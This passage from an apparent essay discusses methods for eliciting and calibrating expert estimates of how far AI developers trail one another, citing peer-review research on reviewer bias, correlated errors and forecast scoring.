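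Hiding names seems to be a poor way to stop reviewers from favouring their own country. Dumlao and Teplitskiy found that it did not significantly reduce this preference, perhaps because reviewers can often guess where a paper comes from. It may work better for AI models, since a tester can show experts two anonymous answers to the same question, although some experts will recognise a model's style.

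**Independent first answers.** If experts hear each other's opinions before they answer, their individual errors start to resemble each other. With a correlation of c between any two experts' errors, the individual part of the panel's squared error rises from σ_individual²/k to

σ_individual²(1 + (k − 1)c)/k

If c is 0.3 in the earlier example, the typical error of ten raters goes up from 4.4 months to 5.4.

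Sharing evidence can still help, as in a Delphi survey. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the reviewers' discussions and 0.586 afterwards. The scores were therefore almost no more reproducible after the discussions and the authors' replies, although this was not a controlled test, because every paper went through the same process. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement after a discussion may reflect authority or group pressure.

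Asking experts to rate only systems they have used, or laboratories whose work they know well, should reduce the influence of press coverage, which was Seki's concern. This leaves fewer raters, but the calculation above shows that losing most of a panel can be worthwhile if the remaining members share much less error.

Specialists can disagree more than other reviewers do. At the Norwegian funders, reviews by outside specialists had about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to disagree less. The specialists may have noticed problems that others missed, or they may have had the hardest applications to judge. Nobody knows which applications deserved money, so the result can't show whether the specialists were more accurate.

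In an Australian trial that Bornmann and colleagues describe, a few expert readers assessed every proposal in their speciality. With 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the researchers (not of the proposals) had a reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about 0.63 for a single reader, roughly twice the usual figure. But readers in one speciality would all have known the researchers' reputations, so some of their agreement may have been shared error.

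Raters with first-hand knowledge also tend to know the people they are judging. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) found that reviewers for the journal *PLOS ONE* favoured authors close to them in the co-author network, even though the journal asked them to judge only scientific validity. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), however, cites limited evidence that reviewers are stricter on topics near their own. A survey could ask experts which systems they have used and where they have worked, then check whether either affects their ratings.

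To calibrate experts' judgments, organisers can ask them to estimate the lag of several developers whose models can be tested, compare the answers with the test results, and subtract the average error from the experts' estimate for a secretive rival. Risk analysts use a related method in which they give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

Suppose three quarters of the squared shared error in the example applies equally to all rivals and the rest is specific to each one. If individual errors are independent across rivals and the tests measure lags exactly, calibrating ten raters on five rivals would cut their typical error from 4.4 months to 3.0. A hundred uncalibrated raters would still have a typical error of 4.0 months.

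The correction fails if the secretive rival differs from the rivals that were tested. Experts might judge open-weight models well because they can use them, yet badly underestimate a laboratory that releases little. The experts must also answer before the test results come out, because someone who has read that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind can repeat that figure without being able to judge the next model.

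Other forms of calibration have a weak record. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials that found no clear evidence of an effective way to train reviewers. Both findings concern disagreement among reviewers, whereas calibrating on testable rivals is meant to correct an error they share.

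"Is China close behind in coding?" has no definite answer. An organiser could instead ask a question that can be scored later, such as the probability that an open-weight model will solve at least 78% of PortBench in CAISI's tests by the end of April 2027. GPT-5.5 reached that score in April 2026, so if an open-weight model does so by then, open-weight models will have trailed GPT-5.5 by no more than about a year on that benchmark.

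One way to score the answers is to square the difference between the expert's probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. An expert who said 80% gets 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so a useful panel should score below that.

The scores show shared error if most of the panel keeps missing in the same direction. Detecting this requires many questions about different developers and dates, because a single surprising release could settle 20 questions about the same month and make the whole panel look much more or less accurate than it is.
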